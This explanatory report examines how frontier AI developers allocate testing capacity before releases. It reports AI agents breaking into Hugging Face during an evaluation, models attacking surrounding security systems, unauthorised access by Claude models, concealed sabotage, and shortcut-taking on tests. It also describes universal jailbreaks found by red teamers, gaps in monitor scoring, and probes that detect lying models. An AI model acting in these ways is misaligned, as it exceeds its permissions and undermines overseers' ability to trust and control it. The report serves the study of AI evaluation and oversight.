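# Incentives for Reserving Evaluation and Red-Teaming Capacity Before Frontier AI Releases

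## What is tested before a frontier AI release, by whom and with what

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system close to the limit of what anyone can currently build. Before a company releases one, its staff and some outsiders test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank, whether it oversteps its instructions when it works alone, and whether its protections against misuse hold. The testing requires rare experts, a lot of computing power, access to the unreleased model, and time.

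Tests sometimes produce surprising results that call for more testing. A company that has already committed all its experts and time must then postpone the launch, drop another test, or release the model with the question still open. It could avoid that choice by reserving some testing capacity in advance, as a hospital keeps some beds empty. But keeping capacity free costs money, and outsiders cannot see how much a company has reserved.

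An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards work. In red teaming, people or systems try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards can be refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters that screen requests and answers, or monitoring of accounts.

### One model on its way to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described at some length how it had tested the model. Before a release, testers evaluate checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at particular points in its training. Training continues between checkpoints, so an early one may behave differently from the model that customers get.

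According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which the model had to pass before any internal use. These evaluations test whether the model stays within the limits its developers intend. OpenAI then restricted Astra's use for a period before making it more broadly available inside the company as a coding agent.

Capability evaluations measure the most dangerous things a model can do. For the most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers even harmful requests, because refusals would hide the ability being tested. In cybersecurity, it ran Astra on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled.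 *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 newer flaws because it worried that the model had seen the test material in training.

OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser, and it produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their test copy lacked some of the real product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On this and other evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its scheme.

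Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. In the summer of 2026, agents running an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. It is unclear how reassuring this result is. OpenAI later added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research makes much the same point about evaluations in general.

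OpenAI then red-teamed the safeguards. Much of this work involved looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks, tried variations on them, and searched for new ones. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on its benchmark, but the search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI added fixes and kept testing them against new and adapted attacks. Four private red-teaming organisations also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own red teamers could often read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while the outside firms saw less. That may explain the different results, or the two groups may have counted different things as a finding.

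The last step is deciding whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. A worrying result does not always stop a release. Anthropic observed some increases in misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but released the model after judging that none was serious enough to affect its assessment.

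Almost any of these steps can send the work back to an earlier one. A failed alignment test sends the model back to its trainers. A capability result above a threshold requires stronger safeguards, which then need their own red teaming. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. After a successful jailbreak, developers fix the weakness and retest. How far back the work goes depends on the fix. If engineers only adjust a filter outside the model, the capability results still hold. If they retrain the model, the earlier results strictly speaking describe a version that won't be released, and someone has to judge which tests to repeat. Work can also go back a step because the test itself was at fault, as with ExploitBench.

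This makes demand for testing hard to predict. A developer can forecast the first round fairly well, because it is a list of planned tests, but the size of each later round depends on the results of the one before. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account by the industry body Frontier Model Forum of its member AI developers' practices, allows only loosely for this uncertainty. It gives a few days to a couple of weeks for closer tests of a model near a threshold, "with additional time if initial findings indicate areas requiring deeper investigation".

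### Who does the testing

The developer's own teams have the fullest access to the model and the machines that run it. Most frontier developers keep these teams separate from the people who build the models, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and may hire outside specialists for questions beyond their own expertise.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety work. For Astra, the nonprofit SecureBio examined biological capabilities and the security firm Irregular examined hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides this work into independent evaluations, reviews of the developer's methods, and probing by subject-matter experts. The experts try realistic tasks and score how much the model helped, whereas red teamers try to break particular safeguards. Where outsiders could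 not practically run a test themselves, they review the developer's methods instead. When OpenAI estimated how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become after hostile retraining, it asked outsiders to check its procedure over several weeks, because few organisations beyond the large laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat the experiment.

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Two developers with launches in the same month may well want the same evaluators. Anthropic has announced a partnership for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access much like an employee's.

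Government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both work with developers by agreement. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, CAISI had by then spent more than a year evaluating OpenAI's models in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical and biological risk, and UK AISI had begun red teaming OpenAI's safeguards that May in a continuing programme not tied to a single launch. A continuing programme differs from a booking for one release because the testers already know the system when something unexpected comes up.

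Companies still choose whether to give the US government access to their models before release. An executive order of June 2026 lets them share certain powerful models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Big Problem With Slowing Down AI*. Taylor (2026), who founded CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not.

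### How a test result comes to matter

In a frontier safety policy, a developer commits to testing for certain severe dangers and sets out what it will do if it finds them. Most of these policies centre on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contain capability thresholds, and nine (not quite the same nine) contain conditions for halting a planned deployment. All twelve provide for their own revision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development as well. Companies began publishing such policies voluntarily, but California's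 Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

Policies mostly express thresholds in words, while many tests produce numbers, so someone has to decide which score crosses a threshold. For three new biology tests, OpenAI set preliminary cut-offs using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A score well below the cut-off settles the question for now, but a score close to it is a reason for further, more expensive testing, which adds to the demand that nobody could plan for.

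### What the testing uses up

Specialist staff are probably the hardest resource to increase at short notice. For one test about failed laboratory procedures, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write up 52 protocols they had used themselves, and 12 independent experts then took the test to provide a human score for comparison. Specialists also cannot easily replace one another, since a virologist is little help with a question about a browser.

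Testing also needs compute, the processing power of specialised chips. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra took an estimated 200,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or a little over eight days on a thousand A100 chips. The estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it. The same kind of hardware can train the next model or serve paying customers, so a developer that keeps chips idle for tests gives up those uses.

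The tests an evaluator can run, and how long they take, depend on the model access the developer provides. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a tester can send in a given time, can stretch a two-day test to two weeks. Some tests need a helpful-only version, which takes extra training to make. Others need access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, because deliberate underperformance may not show up anywhere else. Tests of safeguards need the product as customers will use it. SecureBio, for example, received a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. A developer that releases one model in two forms has more than one product to test. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which has additional safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has relevant safeguards lifted for a few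 trusted partners.

A model that can break into computers also needs a secure place for testing. Irregular reported that it evaluated Astra in sandboxes (closed computing environments) without access to the public internet. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation, and it later paused Astra workloads that did not meet its strengthened safeguards until they complied. A laboratory that is not ready can therefore lose testing time even when staff and chips are available.

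Of the inputs to testing, calendar time is the hardest to expand with money. Automated benchmarks take days, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and expert review takes longer. Simulations of a whole attack, in which novices attempt the steps with and without the model's help, take so many resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model. Some of this work can be done in parallel, but testers can't retest a fix until it has been made. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

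Evaluation capacity is the amount of testing someone can do in a given period with the staff, compute, model access and time available. The scarcest input sets the limit. For example, experts can't test a model without access to a checkpoint, even if they have time and compute to spare. A developer that wants spare capacity for surprises therefore has to reserve enough of every input at the same time.

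### Testing long before the launch

Some risks arise before a model is released. A model that acts on its own could do damage inside the company's network, a model that deceives its testers could undermine later evaluations, and a thief could steal a dangerous model before its developer sells it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises earlier attention to such capabilities. Tests of whether a model would help a novice with a weapon can come late, because the novice generally needs the model to be on the market. Some developers run cheap automated benchmarks during training as an early warning, and a sudden jump in the scores can prompt fuller tests straight away.

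Early testing can also expose faults in the tests. In one biology evaluation, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI found from the transcripts that some interim checkpoints had inferred that there was exactly one, because a variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. It has since retired the test, partly for that reason. Anthropic also examined unfinished models, according to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It checked a sample of 1,000 transcripts from the model's dangerous-capability evaluations for refusals and deliberate underperformance. The sample included transcripts from two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one.

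"Before release" therefore covers much more than the last weeks before a launch. Requests for testing arrive throughout training and internal use, and the people waiting for results include researchers who want to continue a training run and colleagues who want to use the model. Someone at the company could immediately use any expert or chip that a developer keeps unassigned. Who has reason to keep some of these inputs free, and how could anyone tell that they did?

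## How developers divide testing effort among releases

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July. Two days later the attack on Hugging Face began, and some of the agents involved were running on Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Experts who had just helped prepare a release were presumably then needed for an investigation too.

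### What competes for the same testers

A new flagship model takes a great deal of testing. For GPT-5.6, four private red-teaming organisations had access for more than a month, and UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. The search used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 29 days on a thousand A100s.

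Smaller releases can bring new dangers into a product line that used to need less attention. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* describes the model's overall safety approach as similar to the one for earlier Instant models. But this was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both the cybersecurity and the biology and chemistry categories, so it needed matching safeguards, which themselves need testing.

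Models that no customer will ever use also need testing. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one. To test GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model continue recorded internal coding sessions in a simulation and used an automated monitor to grade what it did (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI wants to use this method before future large-scale internal deployments. Models that staff already use need monitoring too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model's work if the teams can't resolve the alert in that window.

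Safeguard retests and incident investigations come at short notice, which favours testers who already know the system. Many of OpenAI's outside red teamers have worked on several launches, and the company says they don't have to start from scratch each time.

Some outside evaluators already work with more than one developer. Irregular tested GPT-5.5's hacking abilities for OpenAI, and later tested Astra's. It also worked with Anthropic to review incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in July and August, and Anthropic then announced plans for METR to review Anthropic's incidents. Irregular and METR may assign different people to each project, but both organisations are small.

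### How developers decide what to test less

The simplest way to save effort is to use one model's test results to assess another. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model but uses more computing power in parallel on each question. It tests Pro separately only where it judges that the extra computing power could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

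A developer can also skip a test that has become too easy. OpenAI didn't run its professional-level hacking challenges on GPT-5.5 Pro because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale, so testing a stronger setting would add little information. For the same reason, OpenAI no longer reports results on the easier school and college versions. Skipping a test this way is fairly safe as long as a harder test replaces it, but replacing it also takes effort.

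OpenAI ran many automated benchmarks on all three GPT-5.6 models but used at least one newer method, deployment simulation, only on Sol. In deployment simulation, the new model rewrites the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and an automated grader estimates how often the model will break the rules once released. OpenAI explained that it was still expanding its use of the method.

The benchmarks that did cover all three models show that a developer that tests only its flagship can miss weaknesses in its smaller models. On a test of requests for gory content, Sol gave acceptable answers 71% of the time, Terra 60% and Luna 59%. Luna was also worse than Sol at completing tasks without overwriting a user's data. Neither result is alarming, since gory content is far less dangerous than help with a bioweapon.

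Red teamers sort their findings in a similar way. For GPT-5.6, outside testers first checked whether an attack worked on several sample requests. OpenAI then ran the promising attacks through longer, more expensive tests in which the model has to carry out a whole hacking task.

A score can also determine which cases a person reviews. OpenAI's monitor scores internal transcripts for misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read those that score 3 or 4. To test how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed its descriptions of known kinds and ran it again. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases at least a 2, but fewer than half kept their 3. Reviewers could therefore miss more than half of the serious cases of a new kind. OpenAI says it is developing further stages that will send unusual cases with low scores to reviewers.

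Sometimes a test doesn't get done. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because the company had trouble moving the other six onto its own infrastructure.

All these rules come from system cards, the documents developers publish at release to describe a model's tests and results. Developers publish much less about how they divide testing effort. Outsiders generally can't tell how many people worked on each release, which job comes first when two need the same virologist, or which tests a team dropped for lack of time. Some insiders may not know either. In April 2025 a former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". That is one unnamed person's experience, and OpenAI may have changed since.

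### An invented example with two releases

Suppose a developer has two releases due at the same time and six team-weeks to test them, where a team-week is one week's work by one equipped testing team. The expected harm from a serious flaw (the chance of the flaw multiplied by the damage it would do) is 20 units for the larger release and 5 for the smaller. Testing a release for t team-weeks leaves a share exp(−0.5t) of this harm undetected, so each team-week catches about 39% of what is left, and the first catches the most. Assume the developer fixes everything it finds.

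If the larger release gets *a* team-weeks and the smaller gets *b*, the harm left over is:

20 × exp(−0.5*a*) + 5 × exp(−0.5*b*), where *a* + *b* = 6

Under the best split, a little more testing would remove the same amount of harm from either release. Because testing works equally fast on both, this occurs when both have the same amount of harm left. Setting the two terms equal gives *a* − *b* = 2 ln 4, or about 2.8. The larger release should get 4.4 team-weeks and the smaller 1.6, which leaves about 2.2 units of harm in each and 4.5 in total.

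If an incident takes three of the six team-weeks, the best split of the remaining three leaves about 9.4 units, more than twice as much as the best split of all six.

| Team-weeks available | Larger release | Smaller release | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 9.4 |

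The incident takes about a week and a half of testing from each release. The larger release loses a third of its share, and the smaller one loses all but about half a working day. In practice a developer would probably skip that half day, and the table shows that it would lose almost nothing by doing so. With less than 2.8 team-weeks in total, the best plan gives the smaller release no testing. Dropping the tests of a minor update can therefore be a sensible response to an emergency, even though it looks careless from outside. A developer with three more team-weeks in reserve could have kept to its original plan, but it would have had to pay for them in quiet periods too.

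The calculation depends on estimates of harm made before testing. If the smaller release actually carried 20 units of expected harm too, the 4.4 and 1.6 split would leave 11.2 units, whereas an even split would leave 8.9. A developer takes this risk when it tests a new model lightly because it judges the model similar to an old one.

Real testing is also more complicated than the example. Specialists can't move freely between releases, and a fix may need another test. If two related models share flaws, work on the flagship also protects the smaller model, so lighter testing of the smaller model makes more sense. The example counts the three weeks spent on the incident as a pure loss, but an investigation might well prevent some harm.

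### Reports of shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. The word "reckless" in the headline came from someone who was testing OpenAI's models at the time. Several other outlets repeated the story, all relying on the Financial Times report.

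OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reports. A former technical employee had criticised the practice of testing checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

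The reply is partly convincing. Calendar time is a poor measure of testing, because automated tests can do in a day what might take people weeks, and a team that has tested several similar models has earlier work to build on. But the reply is not evidence that the shorter tests found as much as longer ones would have, and the public accounts contain no figures that would settle the question. The story is best read as an account of past practice, because both the models and OpenAI's testing have changed a good deal since then.

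In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints. Some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single rate-limited access point with other testers, so they soon reached their quota and couldn't finish large evaluations before the launch.

Good tests had also become expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

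Most of this evidence comes from testers, who have an interest in longer access and better funding. Axios doesn't say how many of them lost time, or on which models. Not all testers had this experience. GPT-5.6's four outside red teams got access on 3 June, about five weeks before the date on the system card, and each had a custom connection that showed them how the safeguards responded. The testers Axios cited may have been evaluating other models or other risks. Developers can also favour some evaluators over others. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. He attributes the short testing windows and limited access to that dependence.

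Anthropic's own admission is stronger evidence, although it concerns training more than release. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company checks the environments in which its models practise tasks and earn rewards, because a faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and a person then had to judge each one. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

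In April it froze all changes to them for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use during the freeze and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so the shortage of reviewers can't explain every failure. Still, automated checks had created work faster than reviewers could do it.

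### The GPT-5.5 retest

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, UK AISI tested the model's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak that took six hours of expert work to develop. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in longer sessions where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

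This was a shortfall, meaning testing that was needed before a release but couldn't be done in time. OpenAI doesn't mention a lack of testers in its explanation. UK AISI had the people but lacked a working copy of the right version before the launch. OpenAI doesn't explain in the system card why it didn't delay the launch for a corrected version.

OpenAI responded to the concern by saying that other outside red teamers had also tested the safeguards. It reported that the safeguards in the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from those campaigns. It also said it remained committed to working with UK AISI. In the Transformer newsletter article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. Hashim accepted that the updated safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI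 had further protections, such as banning suspicious accounts.

OpenAI answered that it had blocked the jailbreaks the other teams had already found. This is useful evidence that the fixes worked on those attacks, but weaker evidence about attacks that a fresh team might find after the changes. UK AISI had just shown that it could find one in an afternoon.

The testing of GPT-5.6 suggests that the missing retest of GPT-5.5 mattered, because a retest might have found another jailbreak. Over several rounds, UK AISI reported jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and OpenAI improved the system, but UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, and UK AISI expected more red teaming to find similar ones.

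The same release partly tests OpenAI's claim that automation can make up for shorter testing. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's huge automated search succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after further fixes. But human experts at UK AISI kept finding other jailbreaks, so automation had not replaced them for this kind of work. They had unusual help, including access to the exact policy wording and the safety monitor's reasoning, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer.

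### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

After the July breach, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved. They had planned to spend two days on site at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

They had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If the three had divided the transcripts evenly, each would have had to read about 72 a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

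The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators took some time to notice some of its mistakes. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule out that Sol had misled them. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. METR still judged that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

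The extra days made a difference. The investigators worked with about 285 transcripts on the first two visits, and OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute over the three visits. OpenAI was therefore able to provide some of what the investigators lacked at the start, and to its credit it did so at a busy time.

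METR doesn't explain why the team had only three members, so its size doesn't prove that nobody else was available. But the six days on site limited what the investigation could cover. METR and OpenAI agreed at the outset to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. Other people, probably with similar skills, would have to answer those questions.

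### Anthropic moves its engineers

Anthropic disclosed a much larger reallocation on 31 August 2026. It had begun in early April, when the security team started a company-wide push to strengthen defences, ahead of other work where necessary. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its protection, partly because its Mythos model was now worth stealing. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

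A large developer can evidently move many people when its leaders decide to. But the move took months, and a developer might have only a week or two to respond to a late surprise before a launch. The push also did little for testing. Anthropic acknowledges that it missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

The incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July happened in a third party's test environment where internet access had been left open by mistake. Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and also paused its internal ones for a shorter time.

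Both kinds of evaluation have since resumed under stricter procedures. Anthropic has asked outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, to have the model look for ways out under close supervision, and to check that every task can be solved. It has also asked them to monitor the model continuously during the test and stop any run that goes out of bounds. These precautions are reasonable but take skilled staff and time, so the same evaluation probably now uses more capacity than it did before the summer.

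## What spare evaluation capacity is and how much is worth holding

In 2026, Anthropic staffed its urgent security work by moving people off other work, which took months. A developer could instead hold spare evaluation capacity, meaning testers, chips and test environments that it deliberately leaves uncommitted so that they are free for unplanned testing. A team that happens to be idle this week doesn't count, because a manager may assign it other work tomorrow.

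### What counts as spare

A developer can spend a great deal on testing and still have no spare capacity. If it pays for 40 team-weeks and plans 40 team-weeks of tests, any unexpected work displaces a planned test. A smaller company that pays for ten team-weeks and plans eight has two in reserve. A longer schedule doesn't create spare capacity if the testers spend the extra time on another release, and idle chips are of little use when nobody is free to design a test and interpret the results.

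Spare capacity is also different from a model's risk margin, the gap between the danger the model poses and the limit its developer accepts. A fairly harmless model may have a wide risk margin even when its developer's testers are all busy, leaving nobody free to investigate if a test gives a strange result.

Safety headroom is the amount of unplanned testing a developer could do before a release without dropping or weakening planned tests. It depends on how much testing the spare people and equipment could do together. Suppose two testing teams are free for the three weeks before a launch, which makes six team-weeks on paper. If the model is good at hacking and the company has only one secure environment to test it in, the teams have to take turns, and the headroom is three team-weeks. If the question is about biological viruses and neither team includes a virologist, the headroom for that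 question is zero.

Hospital planners use a similar idea called surge capacity, a hospital's ability to care for a sudden influx of patients. It depends on staff, supplies, space and systems, according to *A method for detailed determination of hospital surge capacity*. Planners can't calculate it from a list of resources alone, because organisation and training also affect how many patients the hospital can treat.

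*Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* distinguishes three levels of surge capacity. At the conventional level, a hospital works as it does every day. At the contingency level, it uses staff and rooms in unusual ways, but with little effect on patient care. At the crisis level, care falls below the usual standards. Safety headroom corresponds to the first two levels. A developer that handles a surprise by halving its planned red teaming has moved to the crisis level, even if it still marks every test on its list as done.

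People inside an organisation may not know how much spare capacity it has. *Quantitative Assessment of Surge Capacity in Rwandan Trauma Hospitals* reports on a survey that asked emergency and surgical staff how many casualties they could take while maintaining routine care. The 32 respondents gave an average of 13, but they agreed poorly on most questions other than the availability of CT scanners and intensive-care beds, which are easy to count. Less senior staff also reported higher capacity than their seniors. A survey of testers at an AI company might well produce similar results.

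A developer with plenty of headroom can do more testing but may still fail to get an answer. For example, three more weeks with a poor benchmark may add very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that current methods give unreliable assessments of what AI models can do and how they tend to behave.

### Borderline cases

Many testers will be doing other useful work when a surprise arrives, such as building a benchmark for next year. They can still be part of the reserve if their managers have agreed in advance to release them and they can switch quickly. If each handover takes three days, a team with three weeks before the launch can contribute 12 working days instead of 15. The interrupted work must also be able to wait, because if the next release needs that benchmark, the developer has only postponed the shortfall.

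An outside evaluator who might be free is harder to classify. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) has a useful test, although it is about governments responding to AI crises. A capability counts as "deployable" if a competent government could field it within the timescale of the crisis without specific preparation. Otherwise the government has to develop and position it beforehand.

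An evaluator counts towards a developer's spare capacity only if the two can agree terms, arrange secure access and finish the work before the launch. A new evaluator seems unlikely to manage this with two weeks to go. One that already knows the system may, but only if no other developer has booked the same people. Counting a 40% chance of getting five team-weeks as two team-weeks in reserve would be a mistake, because the evaluator is most likely to be busy when launches cluster.

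AI agents can run tests day and night, but someone usually has to check their work. If agents can complete 50 tests a week and the only qualified reviewer can judge five, the headroom is five tests a week, and adding agents doesn't raise it. METR's investigators faced the same limit when they used agents at OpenAI. Agents add headroom when they make review faster, for instance by pointing the expert to the right page of a transcript. A developer could also accept most results unchecked, but that weakens the test if an expert normally checks them.

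### Whether one input can replace another

The examples so far treat the scarcest input as a fixed limit, but a developer may be able to make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. In that case, the reserve doesn't need to hold every input in equal measure.

It is difficult to make up for a lack of expertise by adding more evaluators. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that ten thousand less expert evaluators couldn't replace a hundred highly expert ones in writing test questions that challenge frontier models, because they would mostly write easy and medium questions. Credentials aren't enough either, because a distinguished professional who doesn't know how AI systems fail may write questions that miss the point. This argument is about building benchmarks, and less specialised staff can probably do more when the job is to replay known jailbreaks or sort transcripts.

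Compute can also be irreplaceable. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's measured performance depends on how much compute it gets while working on a task and how the test allocates that compute. Differences between frontier models are often clearer when the models get a lot of it. A developer that reuses last year's compute budget may therefore miss an improvement in the new model. Scores can also level off because the test limits steps or time, even though the model could have gone further. More staff couldn't correct such a result without the chips to rerun the test.

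Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far an auditor's access to a model, number of queries and compute could replace one another. Their auditors were probes, small neural networks trained to inspect other models, and they used probe size as the measure of compute. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. They trained probes at every combination of the three inputs, with 64 runs for each. Where two combinations did equally well, an auditor could trade one input for another.

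The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two categories) with gaps of different sizes. The probes that estimated these gaps had 500 to 200,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and used 4 to 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, which the auditor could already see.

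In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to an input other than the one the auditor had sent. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers, up to 1,400 queries for each and probes of up to 100,000 parameters. They scored the probes by AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

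Probes given only the answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they had. Averaged over the other settings, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 gained little, and larger probes rarely helped. These figures depend on how cleverly the developer cheats. The researchers had chosen substitute inputs on which the model's confidence was about the same as on the real ones. With a cruder method, the raw score alone gave nearly perfect detection.

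The third task comes closest to testing a frontier model. The probes had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). In the training transcripts, the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about a simple fact. The probes had 1,200 to 30,000 parameters and learned from 100 to 3,000 transcripts. The table gives the largest probes' average AUROC across the four models.

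| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Thirty times as many transcripts didn't quite make up for the missing hidden layer, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.92. Each hidden layer after the first added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. On Mistral, more data did make up for the missing access, since 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.88 and 100 transcripts with one scored 0.85. A developer that measured the trade-off between transcripts and access on one model could therefore get it wrong on the next.

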